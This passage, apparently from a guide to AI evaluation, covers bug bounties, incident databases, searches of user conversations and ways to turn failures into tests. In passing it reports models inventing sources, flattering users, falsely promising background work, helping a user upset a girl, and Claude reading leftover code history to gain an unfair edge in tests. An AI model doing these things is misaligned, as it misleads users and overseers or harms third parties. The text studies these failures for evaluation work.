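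For example, suppose that, according to its documentation, a model invents a source in 2% of answers. A single invented source is then no surprise. But if a researcher asks about 20 Norwegian court cases and the model invents sources for 6 of them, bad luck is very unlikely to be the explanation. At a rate of 2%, 6 or more failures out of 20 would happen about twice in a million attempts. This calculation only applies if the researcher chose the 20 requests in advance and reports every answer. Someone who tried 1,000 prompts and submitted only the 20 worst answers could make a model that performs as documented look far less reliable than it is. The DEF CON software logged every prompt and output, so the judges could check for this.

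During the first day the judges introduced two prizes, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants soon began mass-producing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and by the evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for those. McGregor and colleagues still think the small prizes were worthwhile. One security engineer who started with single prompts later demonstrated systematic flaws and earned $2,350 in total. Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it made up, and the organisers changed the documentation to rule out that use.

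The exercise also showed why a report has to specify how testers accessed the model. While reviewing the submissions, the organisers found that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than intended. Some of the jailbreaks were therefore due as much to the event's setup as to the model.

Companies now write similar thresholds into their rules. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in March 2026, doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. Such rules keep the number of submissions manageable, but they also make a bounty unlikely to uncover everyday failures, such as a model ignoring a requested format.

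Reviewers spend a lot of time on invalid reports because they have to read them carefully before rejecting them. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each submission to a small peer review. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of ordinary software security, collected 9,942 public reports from the bounty platform HackerOne, of which 1,400 were invalid. The paper also describes a surge of AI-written reports that look convincing but contain fabricated evidence.

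Zheng and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the filtering. GPT-5 caught only about 28% of the invalid reports and wrongly rejected about 9% of the valid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the 86% it would have scored by approving every report. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, and reports of AI flaws may be easier or harder to judge than these. But anyone using a model as a filter should measure how many invalid reports it catches, rather than its overall accuracy.

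### Incident databases and legal duties

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm, and both depend heavily on press coverage. They cover many companies, including ones that would never publish their own failures, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they mostly hold high-level information. News stories seldom include the full transcript or the model's version, so engineers can learn what kind of harm to test for but can't rerun the case.

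Incident counts are hard to interpret. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that coverage of one event can continue for months, so a single incident may become several entries. Other incidents never appear, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on news over-represent large English-speaking companies. A rising count also doesn't establish that AI is doing more harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that journalists report more incidents when AI gets more public attention and may report fewer as it becomes routine.

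News coverage also favours sudden events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and argues that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably under-counted because there is no single event to report. All the accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none came from a child. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) says that the press tends to overlook technical incidents in which nobody died, and proposes searching publicly available material for them directly.

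The law requires companies to report incidents themselves only when they are very serious. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". National Law Review lists what qualifies: unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A California State Assembly analysis puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer would probably not have to report that its chatbot had recommended a fatal dose to one patient.

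Under the EU's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents if their general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for those systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. New York will require reports within 72 hours, and Illinois has a similar law, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that neither takes effect until January 2027.

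### What 715 reports leave out

The invented assistant from earlier has 1,000,000 conversations a month. Suppose its users report 1 of every 50 format failures, 1 of every 200 invented sources, 1 of every 4,000 cases of flattery and 1 of every 100 wrong doses. These rates are also invented.

| Failure | Cases per month | Reports | Expected in 500 random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters a user about a bad plan | 40,000 | 10 | 20 |
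| Ignores a format the user asked for | 30,000 | 600 | 15 |
| Invents a source | 20,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Gives a wrong drug dose | 500 | 5 | 0.25 |

The developers receive 715 reports for 90,500 failures, or fewer than one report per 100 failures. Format failures make up 84% of the reports but only a third of the failures. Flattery is the most common problem but produces only 10 reports, so developers could easily mistake it for a few odd complaints.

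A team that reads 500 random conversations and finds 20 cases of flattery can estimate that flattery occurs in about 4% of conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.3% to 5.7%. This is enough to establish that flattery is a serious problem, which the reports didn't show. If the team also finds 15 format failures, it can't conclude that flattery is more common, because chance could easily explain the difference.

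The team can also use the sample to estimate how often users report each kind of failure, which it can't work out from the reports alone. If 15 of 500 sampled conversations have a format failure, then about 30,000 of a million conversations a month have one. If the team receives 600 reports of format failures that month, users report about 1 in 50.

Random reading is still unlikely to find the wrong doses, since 500 conversations have a 78% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the team would have to read about 6,000 conversations (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995), and the readers would have to know enough about medicine to recognize the error.

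The five reports are more valuable here than the sample, because the team can use them to decide where to look. Suppose 10,000 of the month's conversations mention a drug dose and all 500 errors are among them. A pharmacist who reads 100 of these at random should find about 5 wrong doses, and the chance of finding none is 0.6% (0.95^100). A search for drug names will miss some conversations, such as those where the user writes "the little white pills", but it still works better than sampling from all the month's conversations.

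### Looking for users whose mood worsens

Reading conversations is slow, so developers would like a model to pick out the ones that deserve attention. One clue is the user's mood. *Reading Between the Lines*, the study of Google's coding assistant, used a language model to classify the feeling in each follow-up message. Users rated only 0.6% of turns, but the model found positive or negative feeling in about 8% (7% negative and 1% positive). When people checked a sample, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels. The researchers had to filter out pasted error messages because the model kept labeling them as anger.

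Conversations with negative messages were also longer, at about 10 turns compared with 4 for neutral ones, which fits what the students in the MonitrLLM pilot experienced. But a developer's mood doesn't always reflect whether the answer was correct, since they may get annoyed at a correct answer they don't understand or thank the assistant for code with a subtle bug.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. In each conversation they found, the judges checked whether ChatGPT had done something that might explain the change, and quoted their evidence. Models then grouped the findings into common themes. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

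A doubled likelihood is helpful but modest. If 2% of other conversations broke a rule, 4% of these would, so 96 out of 100 would be false alarms for anyone relying on mood alone. The judge's second step is therefore very important.

The method turned up failures that would be hard to anticipate. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but didn't make clear whether that meant certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which and wrote code that deleted the rows, and the user lost data. Nothing looked wrong until the user came back annoyed. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

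Sheahan also checked whether the judges could detect known differences between models. The judges found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o, for example, which matched what users had posted online. More capable judges agreed more closely with human experts about how severe a failure was, so this approach should work better with current models than it did with GPT-5.

But a search for upset users tends to miss flattery, because flattered users don't get upset, at least not during the conversation. Sheahan reports that judges sometimes noticed problems that users seemed unaware of, but the search still starts from conversations in which something upset the user. One conversation, in which ChatGPT polished a message that may have been part of a romance scam, was found only because the judge took the pleas for money as a sign of the user's own distress. In the invented example, a search by mood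 would find many of the format failures but very little of the flattery.

### Conversations that developers can't read

Developers can read only some of their users' conversations. OpenAI's judges searched only conversations from users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude. It keeps an individual user's Claude Code data for five years if the user allows its use for model improvement, and for 30 days if not. Some business customers have an agreement under which Anthropic retains nothing, so nobody at Anthropic can later review a conversation that went wrong.

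Sharing a transcript can also expose more than the user realises. After the rating question, Claude Code may request permission to look at the session. If the user agrees, the software removes text that matches known patterns of passwords for online services before it uploads the transcript. It sends source code and file contents unchanged, so many companies will refuse.

A developer can only draw a random sample from the conversations it is allowed to read. If hospitals and law firms opt out of sharing theirs, the developer could miss many of the model's medical and legal mistakes and wrongly conclude that they are rare. A hospital can partly solve this by reviewing a random sample of its own conversations and telling the developer how many failures it found, without sharing the transcripts.

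### Searching for weaknesses automatically

Automated search can find failures without users' conversations. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own test questions and concentrates on the areas where a model keeps failing. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter writes a new question and checks the correct answer. The target model then answers the question, and an AI judge compares its answer with the correct one. The system alternates between exploring new topics and writing close variants of earlier questions.

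Its tests form a tree, in which each new question branches off an earlier one. To decide which branch to extend, the system gives each one a score of

p + β√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of tests in that branch so far, p is the share of them that the model failed, N is the number of tests in the larger branch it belongs to, and β is a constant that the user sets. The first term favours known weak spots and the second favours branches that the system has hardly tried. For example, let β be 0.5 and N be 20. A branch with 6 failures in 10 tests scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, while one with 1 failure in 2 tests scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11. The system extends the second branch, even though its failure rate is lower, because two tests are too few to write it off.

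Huang and colleagues compared the failures the system found with those from the fixed benchmarks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the system found 10 distinct groups of failures and the benchmarks found 4. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, the figures were 11 and 2. The system found more groups for DeepSeek even though those groups contained fewer failures in total, about 108 compared with 121 from the benchmarks. Each test case cost less than 10 cents.

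The failure rates from such a search don't show how common failures are. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, failed 86% of the questions derived from the MMLU benchmark, but the system was looking for questions the model would fail. Huang and colleagues also restricted the search to questions with a verifiable answer. The search could therefore find the invented assistant's wrong doses, which can be checked in a pharmacist's handbook, but not its flattery.

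Reusing questions that other models have already answered takes less work. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups benchmark questions mainly by which models get them wrong, rather than by topic, and then tests a new model on a few questions from each group. Saban evaluated this method by holding out each of 18 models in turn and ranking its weaknesses from a small number of questions. With 50 questions chosen this way, the ranking's agreement with the true one was 0.81, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions.

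Random selection is a weak baseline, however. Spreading the 50 questions across the original benchmarks gave 0.64, and with 100 questions this method did slightly better than Saban's (0.76 against 0.74). Saban's grouping is most useful when tests are so expensive that an evaluator can run only a few dozen.

Saban applied the same method to 363 tasks that take several turns of conversation. The largest group contained 162 tasks, most of them six turns long, and all five models failed them. In the MonitrLLM pilot, the students' conversations may have been long because they were going badly. Here the number of turns was fixed in advance, so the result suggests that long conversations are also harder for the models.

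## Sorting failures and deciding which come first

After a month of collecting reports and reading transcripts, the makers of the invented assistant have 715 complaints, 45 failures from their random sample and about five wrong doses that a pharmacist found. Error analysis sorts such cases into a short list of named problems and counts the cases in each. The team can't fix everything at once, so it then has to choose which problem to work on first.

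### From notes to failure types

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, divide error analysis into four steps. The technical names come from qualitative research in the social sciences.

1. Gather transcripts that represent how people use the product. A team with no users yet can start with artificial requests.
2. Read each transcript and write a free note on anything that went wrong ("open coding"). Someone who knows the subject should do this.
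3. Group similar notes into named failure types and count each type ("axial coding"). The list of types is a failure taxonomy.
4. Read more transcripts until new ones stop adding types or changing the existing ones ("theoretical saturation").

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend reading at least 100 transcripts, the first 30 without AI help, and continuing past 100 while the team is still learning something. For a product already in use, *AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh transcripts every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. These rules of thumb come from consulting and teaching, not from experiments.

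Suppose the assistant's reviewer starts with these eight notes:

| Note | Failure type |
|---|---|
| Asked for a table, got five paragraphs | Ignores a requested format |
| Wants to put all savings into one stock; reply calls this "bold" and mentions no risks | Flatters the user |
| Cites a court case that doesn't exist, then bases its advice on it | Invents a source |
| Asked for 100 words, got 340 | Ignores a requested format |
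| Calls a business plan "ready for investors"; the plan has no revenue | Flatters the user |
| Links to a report that doesn't exist | Invents a source |
| Asked for French, got English | Ignores a requested format |
| Promises to email a summary; the app can't send email | Promises what the product can't do |

The reviewer writes all the notes before filling in the right-hand column. Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed rubric beforehand, because reviewers working from a list tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. They also suggest that beginners record only the first failure in each transcript, since later ones often follow from it. In the third note, the advice was bad because the court case was invented, so recording both would count one problem twice. The reviewer doesn't try to explain the failures yet, so the missing email feature belongs on the list even though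 the fix may have nothing to do with the model.

Grouping failures takes judgement, and the choices affect the ranking later. The French note, for example, could have been a type of its own. If the team splits the assistant's 30,000 monthly format failures into 15,000 with the wrong length and 15,000 with the wrong layout, each type becomes less common than invented sources. A sensible test is whether the cases in a group need the same fix. Husain and Shankar warn that a language model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although the first is a stability problem and the second is slowness.

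Saturation only covers failures common enough to turn up. Wrong doses are the most severe type, but they are so rare that a team could follow the stopping rule correctly and still miss them without the pharmacist's targeted search.

### How much of the sorting a model can do

Once a person has annotated the first 30 transcripts, Husain and Shankar would let an AI agent search the rest for similar failures, propose groupings and suggest which types apply to each new note. The person accepts or rejects every suggestion. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that does this continuously. It updates the taxonomy while the reviewer works, checks earlier transcripts for each new pattern and picks which transcripts to read next.

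Their guidance still leaves four jobs to people: writing the first notes, checking the proposed groups, confirming the labels the team will later use to test an automatic grader, and working out root causes. If an agent wrote the first notes, its early guesses could influence what the reviewer notices. A model may also file complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, hiding the fact that users keep complaining about slow responses.

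Some evidence suggests that this is too cautious. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, automated every step, including the first notes. One AI agent annotates each transcript, another groups the notes, and a third merges the groups into a running list of failure types. The system stops when two rounds in a row add almost no new types. Lu and colleagues compared its lists with lists experts had made from about 500 transcripts on each of three agent benchmarks. Using GPT-5-mini, the system recovered 73% to 91% of the experts' failure types. It also found types the experts didn't have, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

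That is impressive for a small model that is now old. But for individual transcripts, the system's failure types covered the experts' explanation only 58% to 88% of the time, and another AI model judged what counted as covered. The transcripts also came from benchmark tasks such as online shopping, where the goal is clear from the start, while in a real product much of the difficulty is deciding what the company wants.

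Husain (2026) tested Anthropic's new evaluation tool on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. It was better at finding failures in one pass than any other tool Husain had seen. But it then asked users to pick a failure to build a test for, and recommended one about transferring calls, before they had read any conversations, so they couldn't know whether the problem was real or worth the effort. Husain teaches a course on human-led error analysis, so a sceptical review is unsurprising, but the complaint seems right. A model can now produce a good list of failure types, but someone who understands the product still has to decide which ones matter.

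### Would another reviewer get the same counts?

Husain and Shankar recommend that most companies let a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", make the final decisions. This avoids arguments and keeps the labels consistent, but nobody finds out whether a second expert would have counted the failures differently.

Researchers who do use several reviewers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

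κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each of them labels 20% of transcripts as flattery. They would agree on 68% (0.2² + 0.8²) even if they labelled at random. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is much less impressive than 80% sounds.

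Reviewers often disagree at first about how to sort failures into types. In the pilot for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement (kappa) was only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases were borderline and the reviewers understood the finer types differently. In the final study it was 0.65 for failures collected from GitHub and 0.72 for failures from the research literature. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports 0.85 among three experts, but only in the fifth round of labelling. Agreement was easier to reach on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the written report, than on failures that require a judgement about how the agent was thinking.

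For the invented assistant, the count of format failures is therefore probably more trustworthy than the count of flattery. Anyone can see that a reply isn't a table, but two people may well disagree about whether "bold" was flattery or tact. When reviewers disagree, Husain and Shankar suggest finding the rule that would have settled the case, adding it to the definition and relabelling the affected transcripts.

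### Severity scales

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms reported in the press, has used a severity scale with written definitions. "Negligible" harm is a minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy, "moderate" harm includes injuries, and "severe" harm includes a small number of deaths or grave injuries. Ignoring a requested format is negligible. The scale also counts near misses, so a potentially fatal dose is severe even if a nurse catches it in time. Flattery about a bad plan is harder to place because the harm depends on whether the user follows the plan.

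MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses a language model to rate the same database's incidents on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how well people agree on an earlier version with ten kinds of harm. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents, which made 100 ratings. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31. Several AI models matched this low level of agreement when MIT compared them with the reviewers' final consensus.

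Medicine has been rating harm for longer, and agreement between raters varies. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* found a kappa of only 0.21 among Korean nurses who used a standard harm scale, and attributes this to a lack of training. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers rated the harm in patients' complaints and reached a weighted kappa of 0.63 after setting aside reports with too little information.

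Medical AI studies also use the World Health Organization's harm levels. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) has clinicians rate bad advice as None, Mild, Moderate, Severe or Death, and takes the more severe label when two of them disagree. This rule is cautious, but it pushes the ratings upwards. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, combined the WHO definitions with a rating of how far an action's benefits outweigh its harms, and collected 12,747 specialist ratings of 4,249 possible actions. The specialists' ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time, which Wu and colleagues counted as agreement.

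Wu and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the AI left out something the patient needed. Reviewers writing notes could easily miss these because nothing in the reply looks wrong.

People seem to agree more about which failures are worse than about how bad each one is. For *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated prompts involving harms to disabled people. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so some raters were much harsher than others, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99).

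Multiplying severity by prevalence requires knowing how much worse one failure is than another, but a five-level scale only ranks harms. If a team uses the level number as a multiplier, a fatal error counts as five times as bad as a trivial one, and the assistant's 500 wrong doses score 2,500 while the ignored formats score 30,000. The 0-to-7 severity score that Sheahan had AI judges assign at OpenAI would cause the same problem if anyone multiplied by it, but it was fine for Sheahan's purpose, which was to check the judges against human experts. A team that wants to multiply has to choose a separate weight for each level.

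### Ranking the four failures

Suppose the team weights each failure by how bad it judges it to be, giving an ignored format a weight of 1, flattery about a bad plan 3, an invented source 4 and a wrong dose 500. These weights, like the rest of the example, are made up.

| Failure | Reports | Cases per month | Weight | Cases × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a format | 600 | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
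| Invents a source | 100 | 20,000 | 4 | 80,000 |
| Flatters a user about a bad plan | 10 | 40,000 | 3 | 120,000 |
| Gives a wrong drug dose | 5 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |

Ranking failures by number of reports puts format first, then sources, flattery and doses. This ranking is easy to calculate, but it mostly reflects what users notice. Ranking by estimated prevalence moves flattery to the top and leaves doses at the bottom. Ranking by severity alone puts doses first and format last, but it would also put a slightly worse failure that happens once a year above one that happens every minute. Multiplying prevalence by severity gives doses, flattery, sources and format, the reverse of the order by reports.

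Suppose someone on the team thinks a weight of 500 for wrong doses is far too high and proposes 50. Wrong doses then score 25,000 and drop from first place to last. The prevalence estimates are the same, so the drop is due entirely to the change in weight. Wrong doses need a weight above 60 to outrank format, above 160 to outrank sources, and above 240 to outrank flattery.

The team should therefore argue about the weights openly, restating them as trade-offs. A weight of 500 means that preventing one wrong dose is worth as much as preventing about 167 cases of flattery, while a weight of 50 makes it worth about 17. Part of the disagreement may be factual. If both sides think a serious injury is as bad as 50,000 ignored formats, the weight should be 500 if one wrong dose in 100 leads to such an injury, but 50 if only one in 1,000 does because pharmacists and package leaflets catch the rest.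 The team could investigate how often wrong doses cause serious injuries instead of debating it.

The prevalence figures aren't exact either, because they come from a random sample of 500 conversations, which contained 20 cases of flattery and 10 invented sources. The 95% intervals for the scores are about 69,000 to 171,000 for flattery and about 31,000 to 129,000 for invented sources. These overlap, so the team can't be confident which of the two comes first, though this may not matter much for deciding what to work on next.

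The last consideration is whether anyone can fix the problem. Husain and Shankar observe that many teams find their model doesn't follow preferences they never put in the prompt, such as a wish for short answers. Those teams should correct the prompt before building an elaborate test. Suppose one day's work on the assistant's instructions would halve the format failures, while reducing wrong doses by 80% would take 30 days. The format fix removes 15,000 points of weighted harm per day of work, and the dose fix removes about 6,700. Doing the format fix first is reasonable because it delays the dose work by only a day, but a team that always put another one-day fix first would never start the dose work.

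### Failures that should block a release

Multiplying weight by frequency can also rank catastrophes too low. A failure that could kill many people but happens on average once in ten years scores only about 8,300 a month, even with a weight of 1,000,000. That is well below the score for ignored formats. The team could raise the weight again, but then the whole ranking would depend on a guess about an event that nobody has seen. More basically, multiplying treats all harms as interchangeable, and many people would say that no number of badly formatted answers is as bad as a death.

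Such failures are usually taken out of the ranking and given a separate rule. *AI Evals* suggests reporting one pass rate for the checks that must pass before a release and another for the checks that cover problems the team can tolerate. A test case passes only if it passes every check in its group, so a good result on one check can't make up for a bad result on another.

Suppose a new version of the assistant halves flattery but gives 600 wrong doses a month instead of 500. With the original weights, the harm from flattery falls by 60,000 and the harm from wrong doses rises by 50,000, so total harm falls by 10,000. A team that looked only at the weighted total would release a model that gives more people dangerous advice. A rule that wrong doses must not become more common would prevent the release. Husain and Shankar discourage complicated weighted scores for a related reason. When a dashboard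 score rises from 3.2 to 3.7, everybody feels good, but the score doesn't show what improved for users.

Blocking rules don't end the argument about weights, because the team still has to decide which failures go on the list and how much of each it will accept. The team should keep the list short. If flattery, invented sources and ignored formats could each block a release, the team might have to reject a version that nearly eliminated wrong doses but ignored formats slightly more often.

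### Who sets the weights and whose complaints count

A single expert can set weights quickly, but another expert might choose very different ones. *DisaBench* cites earlier research finding that people closer to a social group see harms against it as more severe. If nobody who sets the weights is disabled, the weights for failures that mainly affect disabled users may be too low. The company could ask people from the affected groups to rate those failures, and it could publish the weights it uses.

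Some harms also look small when each conversation is judged alone. Academic researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues about how to report flaws wanted severity for the individual kept separate from severity for society. MIT acknowledges that its scale, which rates single incidents, misses harms that build up across many events. Flattering one user about a business plan may deserve a weight of 3, but if the assistant nudges 40,000 people a month towards bad decisions, adding up the individual cases may not capture the whole effect.

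Complaints are a poor guide to such harms, because users may like the conversations that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples included confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy and writing entire romantic conversations for people to send word for word. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, and it applied to fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In separate data from users who gave feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and some of these users may have been well served. Still, a team that ranked failures by complaints would put these conversations near the bottom,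 and a team that trained its model on user approval might make them more common.

Sorting by prevalence can also hide failures that are concentrated in a small group. Suppose 5,000 of the assistant's monthly conversations are in Welsh and half of those fail. Those failures make up only 0.25% of all conversations, so they would rank low on the list, even though they make the product unreliable for Welsh speakers. The team would notice the problem if it calculated a failure rate for each language.

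The person harmed may not be a user. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and suggested increasingly harsh tactics. Sheahan's judges found the conversation because the user became anxious while waiting for the girl to reply. The girl couldn't rate or report the conversation because she wasn't part of it.

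## Turning a failure into a test

An engineer working on the hypothetical assistant now tries to stop it from making up sources, a problem that about 100 users report each month. The engineer needs a test, because otherwise the only way to check a fix is to try a few questions. Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 real failures and suggests looking for them in the bug tracker and the support queue.

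Suppose one report comes from a tenant who pasted in a lease and asked whether the landlord could keep the deposit to pay for repainting. The tenant also wanted a court case to quote in a letter. The assistant searched the web, the search timed out, and the reply cited a ruling that doesn't exist. (This report and its numbers are as imaginary as the assistant.)

### Reproducing the failure

The engineer first reruns the conversation on the same version of the model, with the same instructions and tools. Because a model's answers vary, one run isn't enough. If the model invents a case 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that 20 runs will show no invented case, so even 20 good answers don't prove that the tenant was mistaken.

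The failed search may matter as much as anything the tenant wrote, so the record has to include it. In *Turning Fails into Features*, Wilinski and Balocco (2025) describe how Zapier, an automation company, tests the agents its customers build. They recommend recording every tool call, its errors, and any processing before and after the model runs. If the record has the same format as the live data, an engineer can load it straight into a test. The test then uses the recorded response instead of calling the live tool, so the search times out on every run, and rerunning a case that sent an email doesn't send it again.

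Each run should also start from a clean environment. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the code history left over from earlier attempts.

### Finding the cause

Next the engineer changes one part of the conversation at a time and runs each version 20 times.

| Version | Runs with an invented case, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 8 |
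| Without the lease | 9 |
| The search works | 1 |
| The tenant doesn't ask for a case | 0 |

The difference between 8 and 9 is too small to show an effect. The drop from 8 to 1 is more convincing, since a gap that large would appear only about one time in fifty if the search made no difference. The assistant seems to invent a case when the user wants one and the search fails.

The engineer can now cut the test down to a two-sentence question and a recorded timeout. The short version is cheaper to run, makes the cause obvious and contains none of the tenant's private details. If the tenant has agreed, the full conversation is also worth keeping, because a model may handle the short question correctly and still fail in the middle of a long exchange.

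### Deciding what counts as a pass

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. "Don't invent sources" doesn't meet that standard, because two lawyers might disagree about whether it rules out a real case with the wrong year, or a real case that has nothing to do with deposits. A better rule would be that every cited case must exist and support the claim it accompanies, and that the model must report a failed search in its reply. The engineer also has to decide whether to accept a wrong year, perhaps allowing it when a reader could still find the case.

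The model also has to be able to tell what counts as passing. Anthropic describes a mistake in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In some tasks, models were instructed to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. The rule about failed searches would be just as unfair if the assistant had been instructed never to mention technical problems.

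The engineer then writes a good answer by hand and runs it through the grader. If it passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one correct answer. The engineer should also run the tenant's original reply through the grader, which should fail it. In Anthropic's experience, when a strong model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is usually broken.

### Choosing and checking a grader

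Anthropic advises grading with a program wherever possible, with an AI model where a program is too rigid, and with people mainly to check the other two. Here a program can look up each cited case in a legal database, but it can't judge whether the case supports the claim, so an AI grader does that. Anthropic also suggests letting an AI grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate grader for each question rather than one for all of them.

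The grader should usually judge the result, not the steps the model took to reach it. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the customer than the expected one. The engineer doesn't need to require a second search after the timeout, because it is also fine for the model to admit that it couldn't find a case.

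Grading errors can be large. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench. The grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

To check the AI grader, the engineer asks a lawyer to label 100 replies. Suppose the lawyer finds 30 bad ones and 70 good ones, and the grader catches 27 of the bad ones but also fails 7 of the good ones. It therefore catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of good replies. If the assistant really fails 10% of the time, the grader will report

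0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%

Suppose a fix cuts the true failure rate to 2%. The grader will report 11.6%, so a four-fifths reduction will look like a reduction of about a third. The engineer can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the difference between the grader's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. For the 18% reported before the fix, this gives a true rate of 10%: (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10). This correction is rough with only 100 labelled replies, and improving the grader would be better.

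### Variations, opposite cases and unseen cases

If the only test is the tenant's question, the engineer may fix only that case. Suppose the engineer adds an instruction to check the search results whenever a user asks for "a case to quote". The test now passes, but a user who writes "says who?" still gets an invented ruling. The test therefore needs to vary the wording, the subject, since the assistant may invent medical studies in the same way, and the cause of the failure, such as a search that works but finds nothing relevant.

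The test also needs cases where citing a source is right. Otherwise an assistant that never cites anything would get a perfect score. Anthropic had this problem when it built tests for web search in Claude. The team wanted Claude to search for the weather but not for who founded Apple, and it took many rounds of changes to get the balance right. For the invented sources, the engineer could add 30 questions where the search returns a real and relevant case. The two pass rates should stay separate, because an average would hide that an assistant that never cites anything scores 100% on the failed searches and 0% on the successful ones.

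Finally, someone other than the engineer should hold back some of the cases. Of the month's 100 reports, the engineer might get 60 while a colleague keeps the other 40 hidden. Suppose the assistant invents a source in 40% of runs in both groups before the fix, and afterward in 5% of runs on the engineer's cases and 30% on the hidden ones. The fix then works mostly on the wordings the engineer saw.

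This only works if the split is by report. If the engineer rewrites the tenant's question ten ways and puts five of those versions in the locked group, the locked cases aren't unseen. An engineer who adjusts the fix five times after looking at the locked results is also fitting it to those cases. Users will send another 100 reports next month, which can replace them. But locked cases can't reveal a weakness in a subject that nobody has reported, so the written variations are still necessary.

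### Regression tests and capability tests

Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do and should start with a low pass rate, which leaves room for improvement. The pass rate on regression tests should be close to 100%, and a drop means that something has broken. Capability tests can later become regression tests. For example, the invented-source tests first measure whether the assistant can handle a failed search at all, and they move into the regression suite once it nearly always can.

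Zapier was trying a similar arrangement in 2025. A regression pool checked that its agents could still do what customers relied on, while an "aspirational" pool held tasks they couldn't yet do, such as making 200 successful tool calls in a row. Wilinski and Balocco treat a score near 100% as a warning that the test set no longer contains interesting problems. This makes sense for the aspirational pool, but a score near 100% is the goal for the regression pool.

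But requiring a 100% pass rate would be a mistake. Suppose a regression suite has 50 cases, and a model that has not regressed passes each one 98% of the time. The chance that it passes all 50 in one run is 36% (0.98^50), so requiring every case to pass would block nearly two out of three such releases. A better rule is to rerun any case that fails. If the model still passes that case 98% of the time, the chance that it fails three or more of ten reruns is less than 0.1%.

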